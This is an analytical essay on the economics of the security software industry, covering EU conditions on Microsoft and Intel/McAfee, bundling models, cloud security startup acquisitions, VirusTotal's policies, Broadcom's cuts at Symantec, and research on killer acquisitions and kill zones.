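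Microsoft added one clause on security after security vendors commented on an earlier draft. It required Microsoft to document every Windows interface that its own security products used, and to let competitors use those interfaces too. For example, if Security Essentials used an interface to scan files as they opened, Symantec could use it as well. Microsoft had to publish this information by the time it released a stable test version of the software. If publishing it openly would create a security risk, Microsoft could instead license it to security vendors for free.

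The undertaking ran for at least ten years, until December 2019, and Microsoft had to give a year's notice before ending it. Companies that signed licences under it could enforce them in court or through arbitration without waiting for the Commission to act.

The equal-access clause did not guarantee competitors any particular level of access. It gave them no right to an interface that Microsoft's own security products did not use. Microsoft could therefore comply by keeping all security products, including its own, out of the kernel. This option became important again after the outage of July 2024.

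### Why a free product can beat a better one

Open interfaces let a competitor's product run, but customers who already have something similar may not buy it, even if it is better.

Suppose a specialist's antivirus product is worth $9 a year to a customer, and its maker has to charge $4 to cover its costs, so the customer gains $5. The version in a software suite is worth only $6 but adds nothing to the bill, so the customer gains $6 and chooses it. The suite's vendor still spends $2 per user on that version, which it recovers in the price of the whole suite. After costs, the specialist's product yields $5 of net value and the suite's version yields $4. To win the customer, the specialist would have to charge less than $3, which is below its cost. Startups that sell AI guardrails face the same problem.

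Bundling looks better for customers who had no protection before. They gain $4 each in net value, while each customer who leaves the specialist loses $1. If 20 of every 100 customers had no protection and the other 80 switch, the gains and losses each total $80. If more than 20 had none, the gains exceed the losses, at least at first.

The harm can grow later if the specialist has large fixed costs. Suppose it has 10 million customers who each pay $4 a year, with $1 covering the cost of serving them and $3 going toward research that costs $30 million a year. If half the customers leave, the rest must pay $6 each for the same research, and the price rises to $7. A home user who values the product at $9 now gains only $2, so many more will leave. A bank that values it at $50 still gains $43 and stays. The specialist may survive by selling to banks, or it may cut its research and lose the banks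 too.

Many economists used to doubt that a company could gain from forcing customers to take a second product. The legal scholar Richard Posner gave the example of a customer who will pay $1 for a calculation that takes one second of computer time and ten punch cards. The owner of the only computer can charge 90 cents for the time and let the customer buy the cards elsewhere for a cent each. If the owner sells the cards itself at 10 cents each, it has to give the computer time away. The customer pays $1 either way, so controlling the market for cards adds nothing to the owner's profit.

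Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, pointed out that such arguments assume the makers of the second product can sell any quantity at the same unit cost, so losing sales could not drive them out. If they have fixed costs, a large company can take enough of their sales to make staying in business unprofitable, which is called foreclosure. In Whinston's basic model, this works only when the company commits itself to the bundle, for example by designing the two products as one. The company then loses its profit on both products whenever a customer refuses the bundle, so it competes harder for each sale.

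Whinston also found an exception when nobody can use the second product without the first. The company then usually gains from good competitors in the second market, because they make its main product more valuable. This fits antivirus software for Windows fairly well, since good security products can help Microsoft sell more copies of Windows. Excluding competitors can still be profitable if customers have an inferior alternative to the main product, or if the second product has another use. Whinston concluded that the overall effect on welfare was uncertain, although in his models prices often rose after the competitor left.

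*Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (Nalebuff, 2004) studies a company that is strong in two products and faces a newcomer with only one. Suppose an antivirus program and an email filter are each worth $5 to a customer, and a newcomer could offer either for $3.50. To protect both markets with separate prices, the established company would have to cut each price to about $3.50 and collect $7. If it instead sells only a bundle for $8, the customer gains $2 from the bundle but $1.50 from the newcomer's product, so the company keeps the customer and collects $1 more. Two newcomers, each selling one of the products, could beat the bundle by giving the customer a combined gain of $3, but both would have to be on the market at the same time.

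### Intel and McAfee

In August 2010, Intel, the largest maker of computer processors, agreed to buy McAfee for $7.68 billion (Burt, 2011, *Intel Gets EU Approval for McAfee Deal*). Intel did not sell antivirus software and McAfee did not make chips, so the deal removed no direct competitor. But the European Commission worried that Intel would use its strength in processors to help McAfee. According to the Commission's *Case No COMP/M.5984* (2011), Intel sold 80% to 90% of the type of processor used in most personal computers. McAfee was second to Symantec in software that protects individual computers, with 10% to 20% of the market.

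The Commission found that large security vendors had advantages, since a vendor with more users, especially in many parts of the world, is more likely to see a new virus early. Only the larger vendors could find new malware quickly and deliver the preventive service customers wanted. Intel argued that small vendors could compete by specialising, but one of McAfee's competitors replied that large companies did not usually consider startups viable suppliers.

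Competitors feared that Intel would give McAfee better access to its processors. For instance, Intel might speed up a sequence of instructions that McAfee's software used and tell nobody else. This would be harder to detect than deliberately slowing down a competitor's product. Intel answered that software makers could discover hidden instructions themselves, but most of the companies the Commission consulted thought this would be slow, expensive and incomplete. Relying on an undocumented instruction would also be risky, because it might change in the next processor.

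The Commission was less worried about discounts for PC makers that bought Intel chips and McAfee software together. Software preinstalled on new PCs brought in only about 10% to 20% of a typical security vendor's revenue, and Intel risked losing processor sales if PC makers disliked the offer. But discounts could do more harm if combined with hidden instructions or with McAfee software built into the chips.

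Intel offered conditions on 5 January 2011. Competitors objected to several of them, and Intel improved its offer within about two weeks.

| Issue | First offer | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features developed with McAfee | Intel could keep the information from rivals | Rivals got the information too |
| Security software built into chips | Rivals could connect to Intel's malware scanner but not turn it off | PC makers could turn off built-in security that interfered with a rival's product |
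| Duration | Five years for chip information, three for built-in security | Five years for both |
| Supervision | Arbitration | An independent trustee and faster arbitration |

The Commission approved the purchase on 26 January 2011. For five years, Intel had to give security vendors the information they needed to use the same processor features as McAfee. This included what each instruction did, its side effects, the errors it could cause and, where relevant, how long it took. Intel had to provide this for free, a year before a new processor went on sale. It also had to assign at least ten engineers to help vendors other than McAfee and Microsoft, but could charge for their time.

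Intel also promised not to design its chips to slow down competitors' security products, or to design McAfee's products to run worse on other companies' chips. A vendor with a complaint could ask arbitrators for a preliminary ruling within a month. If the vendor presented a plausible case, Intel had to produce evidence against it. This made the conditions easier to enforce, because the vendor did not have to prove what had happened inside Intel.

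The terms did not cover phones or tablets, and Intel did not have to optimise its chips for competitors' software. The terms also allowed design changes that slowed a competitor's product, if those changes were a necessary part of a real improvement to the chip. The Commission rejected a complete ban on building security software into chips because it did not want to prevent useful combinations. It thought an off switch would be enough to reduce the risk of a security monoculture.

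The European Commission approved Olli-Pekka Kallasvuo, a former chief executive of Nokia, as the trustee in March 2011, according to its *Monitoring Trustee in Case COMP/M.5984* (2011). He had to report on disputes every year, but there appears to be no published evaluation of whether the conditions worked.

Some complainants had predicted that McAfee's main competitors would leave the market or become much weaker within two to five years. Symantec was still selling security software to companies when the conditions expired in January 2016. That September, Intel agreed to sell a majority of McAfee to the investment firm TPG. The conditions may have protected Symantec, or combining chips with antivirus software may have been less valuable than Intel and its critics expected.

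### What free antivirus did for users

The best evidence for bundling is about people who would otherwise have had no protection. In April 2013 Microsoft reported that about a quarter of the computers it had studied lacked up-to-date antivirus software. Infections were 5.5 times as common on these computers as on protected ones. A quarter is above the break-even point of one in five in the invented example, though that point depends on the dollar values chosen.

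The difference in infection rates probably overstates what antivirus software achieved. People who don't install it may also visit riskier websites or skip updates, and some malware turns off antivirus software after infecting a computer. Still, Windows 8 included antivirus software by default, which can protect people who would never have chosen to install it.

In tests at the end of 2012, the German laboratory AV-TEST refused to certify Microsoft's Security Essentials because it had missed too many new threats. Microsoft replied that the samples it missed had affected only 0.0033% of its customers, and that 94% of those samples had not affected any customer. It had used telemetry, the activity data that products send back from customers' computers, to prioritize the most common malware.

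This was a sensible way for a free product with hundreds of millions of potential users to prevent as many infections as possible. It was less suited to rare threats, because a program written to attack one laboratory or power plant would hardly show up in such figures, however much damage it did. In 2013 Holly Stewart of Microsoft's malware research centre described Security Essentials as a baseline and said a variety of antivirus products was safer than relying on one.

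Defender later improved a great deal, and in AV-TEST's tests of May and June 2019 it received full marks for protection, speed and usability. If the suite's product in the invented example rose in value from $6 to $8 at the same cost, its net value would be $6, compared with $5 for the specialist's product. Customers who chose the free product would then also be getting the better deal overall.

### Which specialist work lasted

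Anti-spyware programs mostly disappeared as separate products. Trend Micro discontinued its own in November 2007 and moved customers to a combined antivirus product. Sunbelt Software stopped selling CounterSpy in May 2011. CounterSpy had originally used GIANT's engine, so Microsoft acquired a competitor's supplier when it bought GIANT. Microsoft's free product was one cause of the decline. Another was that vendors could easily add spyware detection to their antivirus programs. A few separate tools survived, including SUPERAntiSpyware, which still had a paid edition in 2025.

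Free antivirus from other companies lasted longer. McAfee estimated in an internal document cited by the Commission that 40% to 50% of home users worldwide had free products, and it named AVG, Avast and Avira as the leaders. These companies made money by selling extra features to some of their users, so their business survived a free competitor from Microsoft. However, all three brands now belong to Gen Digital, which also owns Norton, Symantec's former consumer business.

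Microsoft's server products eventually lost Sybari's method of scanning email with several engines. If one engine missed a virus, another might catch it, so the method slightly reduced the risks of monoculture. Microsoft kept the feature for some years in Forefront Protection for Exchange, but announced in September 2012 that it would stop selling that product. The next version of its Exchange mail server included a basic scanner with a single engine.

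Research into rare attacks also continued, and small vendors still contributed. In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, discovered the Stuxnet worm while investigating a customer's faulty computer in Iran. The discovery depended on the company having customers in the right place. The worm was designed to damage machines that enriched uranium, and explaining how it worked took months. Symantec, which had far more staff to assign to the work, published one of the most detailed analyses.

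The strongest market for specialists was large organisations, which the Commission found wanted more advanced technology and support than home users did. Like the bank in the example, they had enough at stake to pay for better protection. Symantec combined several products into Endpoint Protection in 2007 and sold it to these customers. Broadcom still maintained it in 2026. New companies could also enter this market. George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer at the time of the Intel deal, co-founded CrowdStrike in 2011 to detect intruders by their behaviour on a company's computers, even if they used no known virus.

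## 2013 to 2020: cloud security startups disappear into platforms, and some open projects survive

Staff at large organisations were also moving company files to online services such as Dropbox and Salesforce, often without asking anyone. Neither antivirus software nor a firewall could solve this problem. A firewall could monitor the office network, but it could not detect an employee at home sharing a file with a stranger. From about 2011 several startups built products to address this, called cloud access security brokers. By January 2018 large vendors had bought many of the best-known startups.

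### How a broker worked

A broker first looked for online services that nobody had approved. It took the addresses that staff computers had contacted from the firewall's logs and checked them against a catalogue of services. *McAfee Bolsters Cloud Capabilities with Skyhigh Networks Acquisition* (Gisser, 2017) reports that Skyhigh Networks, one of the startups, covered more than 20,000 services.

The broker could then enforce the company's rules in two ways. As a proxy, it inspected traffic between the employee and the service. It could also connect to the service's API, the interface a service offers to other programs, and check files already stored there. Suppose a nurse uploads a list of patients to the file-sharing service Box and shares it through a public link. A proxy can block the upload, but only if the nurse's computer sends its traffic through the proxy. A broker that uses the API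 can find the file and disable the link wherever the nurse was working, but someone may have opened the file by then.

Brokers also looked for odd behaviour. Adallom recorded who used each service and flagged "zombie" accounts that had never accessed it, according to IT World Canada's *Microsoft buys into cloud security broker market with Adallom*. Forrester's *Microsoft Acquires Cloud Access Security Intelligence vendor Adallom* gave the example of a user who downloads the customer database on a Friday afternoon.

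The API method works only as far as the cloud provider allows. That became more important when cloud providers started buying brokers.

### The purchases

Assaf Rappaport, Ami Luttwak and Roy Reznik, three former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, founded Adallom in 2012, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft snaps up SaaS cloud cybersecurity startup Adallom for $320m* (2015). Microsoft announced in September 2015 that it had bought the company. Fortune's (2015) two sources disagreed about the price. One said it was $250 million and could grow to $320 million, because Microsoft wanted assurance that Adallom could become a $10-million-a-year business. The other said $250 million was the total. Even the lower price is 25 times that sales figure, so Microsoft probably cared more about what Adallom could add to its other products than about Adallom's own sales.

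That November, Blue Coat, a vendor of web filters, agreed to buy Elastica for $280 million. Elastica, led by chief executive Rehan Jalil, had raised $36 million, according to SC Media's *Blue Coat tacks on Elastica for $280M*. Cisco, the network equipment maker, had agreed to resell Elastica's product only a week earlier, eWeek reported. The following June, Cisco (2016) announced that it would buy CloudLock for $293 million. Business Insider's *Cisco is spending $293 million to buy cloud security company CloudLock* names CloudLock's founders as Gil Zimmermann, Ron Zalkind and Tsahy Shapsa.

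Skyhigh was the last of the four to sell. It had more than 600 corporate customers, including 40% of the Fortune 100, but Forrester's *McAfee acquires CSG / CASB vendor SkyHigh Networks* reported that some investors had become hesitant because key staff were leaving, so Skyhigh might have struggled on its own.

| Startup | Founded | Buyer | Reported price | What became of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
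| Adallom | 2012 | Microsoft, 2015 | $250 million to $320 million | Microsoft Cloud App Security, later Defender for Cloud Apps |
| Elastica | 2012 | Blue Coat, 2015 | $280 million | CloudSOC, which passed to Symantec in 2016 and Broadcom in 2019 |
| CloudLock | 2007 | Cisco, 2016 | $293 million | Cisco Cloudlock, with similar functions later added to Cisco's Umbrella suite |
| Skyhigh Networks | 2011 | McAfee, 2018 | $300 million to $400 million (Forrester's estimate) | McAfee MVISION Cloud, then Skyhigh Security from 2022 |

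Palo Alto Networks, Barracuda, Oracle, Proofpoint and Forcepoint also bought smaller brokers between May 2015 and February 2017, according to Gisser. He thought heavy competition had pushed prices far below the usual level for a market at that stage.

### Features, neutrality and new firms

Microsoft kept improving Adallom's product, which it began selling as Cloud App Security in 2016. The product's catalogue of cloud services grew from about 13,000 at launch to more than 31,000. Microsoft also added controls that let an employee open a document on a personal laptop but not download it.

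In its purchase announcement, Microsoft (2015) promised security across "multiple clouds". The full product monitors services that compete with Microsoft's own, including Google's and Amazon's. But Microsoft also sold a cheaper edition whose controls worked only on Office 365 and which could discover only about 750 other services, all similar to Office 365. Customers who wanted a neutral broker had to buy the more expensive version.

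McAfee had no large cloud service to favour, though it might have favoured its own security products. Forrester said the deal's success depended partly on keeping Skyhigh usable with other vendors' security tools. McAfee sold its business division to an investment firm in 2021, and the new owner spun off the cloud products as a separate company under the old Skyhigh name.

One large broker, Netskope, stayed independent and went public in September 2025. New firms kept appearing, but many chose related problems. AppOmni and Adaptive Shield, which date from 2018 and 2019, look for unsafe settings inside online services. Adallom's founders left Microsoft and in 2020 started Wiz, which scans companies' cloud systems for weaknesses. Google agreed to buy Wiz for $32 billion in 2025. Jalil later founded Securiti, a data security company. The purchases of Adallom and Elastica gave their founders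 money and experience before they started these new companies, although nobody can tell what they would have built if they had not sold.

### Phantom and Demisto

Neutrality mattered even more for security automation, because these products are useless without connections to other vendors' tools. Phantom (started in 2014) and Demisto (2015) ran "playbooks", lists of steps for handling an incident. When an employee reports a suspicious email, for example, a playbook can check its link with one vendor's service, search the mail server for other copies and block the address on another vendor's firewall. A company with ten tools would need up to 45 integrations to connect them all to one another, but only ten to connect them to an automation product.

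Splunk, which sold software for searching logs, bought Phantom in 2018 for about $350 million. Palo Alto Networks bought Demisto the next year for $560 million. Although it sells firewalls itself, Palo Alto Networks maintained Demisto's connections to competitors' firewalls and continued to publish the code for Demisto's connectors under an open licence. This fits Whinston's exception, in which a company gains from good competing products because they make its own more valuable. A customer with a Check Point firewall would have little use for an automation product that could not control that firewall.

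The arrangement still depends on the other vendors. If Check Point restricted its API, Palo Alto Networks could not repair the connection alone.

### Snort and ClamAV under Cisco

Some acquisitions also included a free tool or service that people outside the companies relied on. Martin Roesch wrote Snort in 1998 to search network traffic for signs of known attacks, and later founded Sourcefire to sell products that used it. In 2007 Sourcefire bought ClamAV, a free antivirus program popular on mail servers. Cisco bought Sourcefire in 2013 for $2.7 billion and still maintains both programs.

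Their licence, the GNU General Public License, lets anyone copy and change the code if they pass on the same rights with any version they distribute. Cisco could not withdraw the code it had bought, but it could have closed later versions. Tenable did this in 2005 with Nessus, a free scanner for security flaws, and outsiders developed the last open version into OpenVAS. Snort's users could also have switched to Suricata, a similar program that a nonprofit foundation had released in 2010.

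Cisco also had a business reason to continue. It uses Snort in its firewalls and ClamAV in its protection for Mac and Linux computers, so work on the free programs improves products it sells. In January 2021 it released Snort 3, which it had largely rewritten.

The licence does not give everyone equal protection. Snort needs new rules to recognise new attacks, and Cisco gives paying subscribers the rules its researchers write 30 days before other registered users get them. If attackers are already using a flaw, those other users can go a month without Cisco's rule for it. Sourcefire had introduced a similar delay before the sale.

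### The Zero Day Initiative and its three owners

TippingPoint, which sold devices that block network attacks, started the Zero Day Initiative in 2005, when the equipment maker 3Com owned TippingPoint. The programme pays independent researchers to report software flaws that the maker does not know about. It then informs the maker and gives TippingPoint's customers a filter that blocks attacks on the flaw until a fix is ready. If the maker has not released a fix after 120 days, the programme can publish a limited description of the flaw.

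HP acquired the programme when it bought 3Com in 2010, and Trend Micro acquired it with TippingPoint in 2016. Every owner sold the same kind of device, and the reports improved it. The researchers could sell to someone else if an owner paid too little or held back their findings. The programme's public contest, Pwn2Own, added a category for AI software in May 2025.

Ownership did interrupt the contest once, when HP withdrew from its Tokyo event in 2015 because of export rules, much as Symantec had stopped selling L0phtCrack. The event returned under Trend Micro the next year. The programme also prefers flaws in widely used products, so a researcher who finds a flaw in a rare laboratory instrument may get nothing for it.

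### VirusTotal under Google

VirusTotal began in Spain in 2004 as a free website where anyone could have a suspicious file scanned by many antivirus programs. The programs' makers received new malware samples in return. When Google bought the site in September 2012, VirusTotal (2012) said it would "continue to operate independently". VirusTotal (2018) repeated the promise when it moved to Chronicle, another company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

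By May 2016 VirusTotal was receiving about 1.2 million files a day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry*. Companies could pay for a feed of files and verdicts. Some newer security vendors took the verdicts without sharing their own, and critics suspected that a few of their products did little more than look files up on VirusTotal. Suppose ten vendors each spend $10 million a year analysing files, and an eleventh buys all their verdicts for $500,000. The eleventh can charge much less, and if the other ten respond by cutting research, everyone's verdicts get worse.

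On 4 May 2016, VirusTotal announced in *Maintaining a healthy community* that a company with a scanner would have to add it to the public site to keep receiving other vendors' verdicts. New scanners also needed a certificate or an independent review that followed the standards of AMTSO, an industry group for antivirus testing. Trend Micro said VirusTotal was responding to complaints from Trend Micro and other contributors, according to SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Policy Change Rocks Anti-Malware Industry*. SecurityWeek expected the rules to exclude most newer companies because AMTSO's members were mainly established vendors and testers.

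That prediction was too pessimistic. In August, CrowdStrike added a machine-learning scanner to VirusTotal, and VirusTotal (2016) welcomed another from Invincea the next day. Menn (2016) reported in *CrowdStrike, other cybersecurity firms integrating industry cooperative* that SentinelOne and Cylance were staying out. SentinelOne said that VirusTotal could not use its method of watching how programs behave. Cylance said the change had not affected it, and companies outside the scheme could still get the malware samples. Scanners from SentinelOne and Cylance later appeared on the site.

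The rules may also have encouraged newer vendors to let outsiders examine their products, but they were not the only cause. The head of a testing company told SecurityWeek that these vendors had shown more interest in tests since the start of 2016, months before the rules changed.

Independent researchers face some limits on using VirusTotal. It forbids using its results to compare antivirus products, on the grounds that a scanner on the site may lack features of the full product. That is a fair technical objection, but the rule also protects the vendors who supply the scanners. Researchers also depend on the site for malware. *EMBERSim* (2023), a data set for finding similar malicious programs, provides its labels in a public archive but refers readers to VirusTotal for the programs themselves. In VirusTotal's (2025) price list, scanning is free, but file downloads first appear in a tier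 that starts at $5,000 a year. VirusTotal said it wanted to improve academics' access to advanced features.

No open licence protects VirusTotal. It relies on more than 70 antivirus products, whose makers could withdraw them if Google abused its position. Google also needs VirusTotal's data because it combines that data with research from Mandiant, a security company it bought in 2022, and sells the combination as Google Threat Intelligence. According to Google's *Migration guide for VirusTotal former users*, customers who move to that product keep their existing settings. VirusTotal is therefore less separate from Google than the 2012 promise suggested, even though its founder, Bernardo Quintero, still speaks for it.

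### Broadcom and Symantec

Broadcom was much more selective about what it kept when it bought Symantec's business division for $10.7 billion in November 2019. Chief executive Hock Tan told investors it would focus on the world's 2,000 largest companies and on three product lines: protection for individual computers, web security and data loss prevention. He reasoned that large customers build such products into their systems and cannot easily remove them, while smaller ones are more likely to switch to something new. According to CRN's *Broadcom CEO*, Broadcom planned to cut $1 billion from sales, marketing and administration and raise the division's annual profit, before depreciation and similar costs, from $350 million to $1.3 billion.

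In Broadcom's *AVGO Q4 2019 Earnings Call*, the finance chief said the division's annual sales would start at about $1.8 billion, down from $2.4 billion. Accounting effects explained about $200 million of the drop. The other roughly $400 million, about a sixth of the earlier total, was business that Broadcom expected to lose or give up, especially in services.

Symantec soon closed the website where smaller customers renewed their licences, according to ARN, an Australian trade publication. Unnamed sources told ARN that Broadcom's own sales staff now dealt mainly with the top 20% of customers. *Symantec Enterprise Division*, by the IT services firm Insentra, reported that customers outside the core group had lost access to premium support. Connecting Up, which distributes donated software to nonprofits, had to withdraw Symantec's business products while it negotiated a new contract, and could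 not say even afterwards when they would return.

Broadcom announced its clearest cut in February 2020, when it said it would discontinue two products, Endpoint Protection Small Business Edition and Endpoint Protection Cloud. Both would stop protecting customers' computers on 2 November, and Broadcom advised customers to move to its enterprise product.

Symantec's research was split among three companies. Symantec Research Labs went to the consumer company, NortonLifeLock, and became its research group, according to a company statement quoted in the forum thread *SYMC Enterprise bought, new company*. Accenture bought the services unit, which included threat intelligence and more than 300 employees, as Vumetric's *Accenture to Acquire Symantec's Security Services Unit from Broadcom* (2020) reported. Bugtraq went with it and soon became inactive. Broadcom kept a team that investigates advanced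 attacks. In 2026 the team still included Eric Chien, who had helped explain Stuxnet at Symantec.

Forrester's *Broadcom Buys Symantec’s Enterprise Biz* warned that innovation and customer support often stop after cuts like those Broadcom had made at CA Technologies, an earlier purchase. Symantec replied that Broadcom spent 20% of its revenue on research and development. That figure covers all of Broadcom, including its chip business, so it does not show what happened to Symantec's budget. A reseller who defended the purchase on Symantec's website conceded that the cuts to sales and other non-engineering staff were "substantial and permanent", but thought that a smaller range of products would get more attention.

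Small businesses could at least switch to another vendor, and Analysys Mason (2019) expected the vendors that served them to face less competition. In March 2026, Broadcom (2026) announced a simpler Symantec product for organisations with few security staff, a group it called "historically underserved".

### Why some resources survived

Symantec promised that Bugtraq would remain independent, and Google promised the same for VirusTotal, so these promises do not explain why VirusTotal outlasted Bugtraq. VirusTotal lasted because Google kept selling a product that needed its data, and because dozens of contributors would have noticed at once if the service had stopped. Bugtraq's later owners sold little that depended on approving its messages.

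An open licence lets users continue a project without its owner, but it does not pay anyone to develop it. Development of LLM Guard ended under Palo Alto Networks, although its code is still free to copy. Snort and ClamAV had both an open licence and an owner that used them in its own products. The Zero Day Initiative had no open licence, but it moved from owner to owner along with the devices that made its reports valuable. If Trend Micro stopped selling those devices, it would need another reason to keep running the programme.

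## 2018 to 2026: economists model how the prospect of a sale steers research

Cisco's decision to keep Snort and Broadcom's cuts at Symantec concerned existing products, but the prospect of a sale can affect research much earlier, when founders choose what to build and investors decide what to fund. Economists have studied this since the 1980s. Interest grew when Cunningham, Ederer and Ma presented evidence in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021, circulated in draft from 2018) that drug companies sometimes buy competing projects to stop them.

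### Drug projects that buyers dropped

One of the economists' examples is Questcor, which had a monopoly on a hormone drug for rare conditions such as infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor still in development, and did not develop it. Synacthen would mostly have taken sales from Questcor's existing drug, whereas an independent owner would have gained all of those sales. Economists call this weaker incentive to develop a competing product the replacement effect.

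To measure how often this happens, Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies started between 1989 and 2010. They treated a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that targeted the same condition and worked in the same way. About 23% of the acquired projects overlapped. For each year, they recorded whether a project showed any sign of continued development, such as a new clinical trial or patent application.

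After the purchase, an overlapping project had a 13.4% chance of showing such activity in a given year, compared with 17.5% for other acquired projects. The two groups had looked alike before the purchase. The difference was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs, where the buyer had the most to lose from a new one.

Cunningham and colleagues used this gap to estimate the number of killer acquisitions. If some buyers of overlapping projects stop all work and the rest continue at the normal rate of 17.5%, about 23.4% of these buyers must stop for the average to fall to 13.4%. Only 22.7% of acquired projects overlapped, so killer acquisitions would make up 5.3% of all acquisitions. If the normal rate is instead 19.9%, the rate for projects that nobody bought, the share rises to 7.4%.

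The data fit poorly with innocent reasons for dropping a project, such as a buyer keeping only the best of a startup's projects or buying the startup for its researchers. The gap appeared even among startups with a single drug, and only 22% of the startups' inventors moved to the buyer. Purchases of overlapping projects also clustered just below the price at which companies had to notify US antitrust authorities.

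This test works for drugs because every project goes through the same costly stages, and a commercial database tracks each one whoever owns it. Researchers can also tell from a drug's purpose and mechanism which products it would compete with. A software startup can stop work on a feature without telling anyone, or its code may continue inside the buyer's product under another name. Two prompt filters with the same description can catch different attacks. Buyers of software startups also often want the staff more than the product, so closing a product is weaker evidence of the motive.

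Teh and Wang, in *Startup acquisitions and merger policy*, doubt that killer acquisitions are common in technology. They point out that the classic argument for the replacement effect concerned cheaper ways to make an existing product. If the invention is a new product, a company that owns both the old and new products can set their prices together, so it may earn more from the invention than the startup could. The company may also finish developing the invention at lower cost. The article came from a research collaboration with Amazon, which buys many startups, but Teh and Wang say the views are their own.

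### Startups founded to be bought

In 1988 the economist Eric Rasmusen described entry for buyout, in which a company enters a market hoping that the incumbent will buy it. If many founders think this way, a ban on purchases could reduce the number of startups. Phillips and Zhdanov added in 2013 that purchases can also encourage incumbents' research. In their model, the buyer can use an invention in both its own product and the startup's, which makes the invention more valuable.

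*Killer Acquisitions and Beyond* (Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel, 2024) begins with a simple example in which the effect of a prospective sale on research depends on who gains from the sale. With profits scaled to convenient dollar amounts, an incumbent earns $36 million while it has a market to itself. If a startup invents an equally good product and competes, each company earns $16 million, or $32 million together. Buying the startup restores the monopoly and raises their combined profit by $4 million. The startup could earn $16 million by competing, so the price will be between $16 million and $20 million.

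Both companies can do research, and the cost of research rises with the square of the chance of success. If both succeed, each has an even chance of getting the patent.

| Rule | Startup's chance of success | Incumbent's chance of success | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases banned | 0.1107 | 0.0077 | 0.1175 |
| Purchases allowed, startup takes the whole gain | 0.1382 | 0.0096 | About 0.146 |
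| Purchases allowed, incumbent takes the whole gain | 0.1108 | 0.0062 | 0.1162 |

If the startup gets the whole gain from a sale, it does more research because it can sell for $20 million instead of earning $16 million. If the incumbent gets the gain, the startup's reward is the same as under a ban on acquisitions, but the incumbent does less research. The new product would add nothing to the incumbent's profit, so the incumbent does research only to keep the startup from getting the patent. Losing the patent costs the incumbent $20 million under a ban, but only $16 million if it can buy the startup for that price.

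Solving the same equations for other splits shows that purchases encourage innovation in this example even if the startup has little bargaining power, as long as it gets at least about 4% of the gain. But customers don't benefit from the extra innovation, because the new product is no better than the old one and the incumbent buys every startup that succeeds. If purchases were banned, a successful startup would reduce the price by a third.

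### When companies choose among projects

In their main model, Letina and colleagues let an incumbent and a startup choose among many approaches to the same problem. Some approaches cost more than others, only one will work, and nobody knows in advance which one. A ban on purchases lowers the startup's expected reward, so it gives up the most expensive approaches it would otherwise try. The ban gives the incumbent more reason to do research, but only on approaches the startup is also trying, since only those could produce a competitor. Because this research duplicates the startup's, a ban never raises the chance of innovation in this model.

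Suppose there are 100 approaches. A startup that can sell itself will try the cheapest 15, but only 11 if such sales are banned. The incumbent would try the cheapest 8 even if it had no competitor. The ban then reduces the chance of a discovery from 15% to 11%. If the incumbent would try 20 approaches on its own, somebody tries all 20 with or without the ban, so the ban doesn't change the chance of a discovery.

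A ban on the purchase is harmless to innovation only if the invention would add a lot to the incumbent's profit and the startup would earn little by competing. In a killer acquisition, the incumbent has no use for the invention, so a ban always lowers the chance of a discovery. The case for a ban can therefore be clearer when the buyer intends to use the startup's product, because the ban may increase competition without reducing innovation.

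Letina and colleagues still think a ban is justified in many cases, because more competition can be worth some lost innovation. They also considered milder policies. A tax on acquisitions would probably reduce innovation, while lower taxes on stock market listings would increase it by giving startups a better alternative to a sale.

Another model, fitted to US data on startup purchases and patents, suggests that a ban could raise growth slightly, by 0.03 percentage points a year, and welfare by 1.8%. In this model, described in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition's *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research*, purchases lead to more startups, but incumbents innovate less themselves and companies put a smaller share of startups' ideas into use. Its result differs from Letina and colleagues' partly because their chance of innovation includes discoveries that the buyer shelves,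 whereas an idea adds to growth only if somebody uses it.

### Which products startups build

A startup that hopes to sell may also choose a different kind of project. *How Do Start-up Acquisitions Affect the Direction of Innovation?* (Moraga-González, Dijk and Motchenkova, 2021) models a startup that divides its investment between a project that would compete with the incumbent and one that would not.

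Suppose an AI security startup can build either a prompt filter that competes with an incumbent's filter or a tool for finding agents' unreported mistakes, which no incumbent sells. The filter would earn the startup $5 million and cost the incumbent $10 million in lost profit. The tool would earn $7 million, so a startup that cannot sell itself will build it. If the incumbent can buy the startup, the incumbent avoids the $10 million loss and the startup gives up $5 million, for a joint gain of $5 million. If the startup receives half of that gain on top of the $5 million it gives up, it makes $7.5 million from the filter and chooses it over the tool.

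Moraga-González and colleagues found that a ban on startup acquisitions could either help or harm consumers, depending on which product they need more. In a later paper, *Start-up Acquisitions and the Entrant's and Incumbent's Innovation Portfolios*, Dijk, Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2023) let the incumbent choose its projects too. In that model, the usual incentive to innovate for a buyout dominates only if the startup has enough bargaining power.

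Teh and Wang explain that the prospect of a sale favours the product that creates the larger gain when the two companies combine, which is not always the more disruptive one. If the filter in the example would earn the startup $9 million on its own, a purchase would add only $1 million. Startups may also build products that complement an incumbent's, because a good fit makes the startups more attractive to buy. Teh and Wang mention cybersecurity startups that design their products to work well with Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. This helps those clouds' customers but may leave the startups less time to support other systems.

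### Copying, waiting customers and kill zones

A kill zone is an area near an incumbent's business where startups avoid building or cannot raise money. Economists have proposed several ways one could arise.

In *The "kill zone"*, Shelegia and Motta (2021) model how the threat of copying can deter a startup from competing with an incumbent. The startup sells a product that complements the incumbent's and could use the income to develop a competing one. The incumbent can copy the startup's current product, which reduces that income and makes it harder to raise money. The startup may therefore develop another complement instead, which the incumbent has less reason to copy. Shelegia and Motta compare this with Microsoft's response to Netscape. In 1996, Bill Gates feared that Netscape's browser would grow into a replacement for Windows, and Microsoft invested heavily in its own browser. Netscape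 soon had to give its product away.

This result depends on the startup needing its current income to finance the next product, so a startup with plenty of investor funding would be less vulnerable. In a version published in 2025, Motta and Shelegia found a similar effect when copying directly reduces the profit the startup can expect from competing. Allowing the incumbent to buy the startup makes the kill zone smaller in the 2021 model, because the startup can hope that the incumbent will pay to avoid competition. But the incumbent may also copy the product to lower the purchase price.

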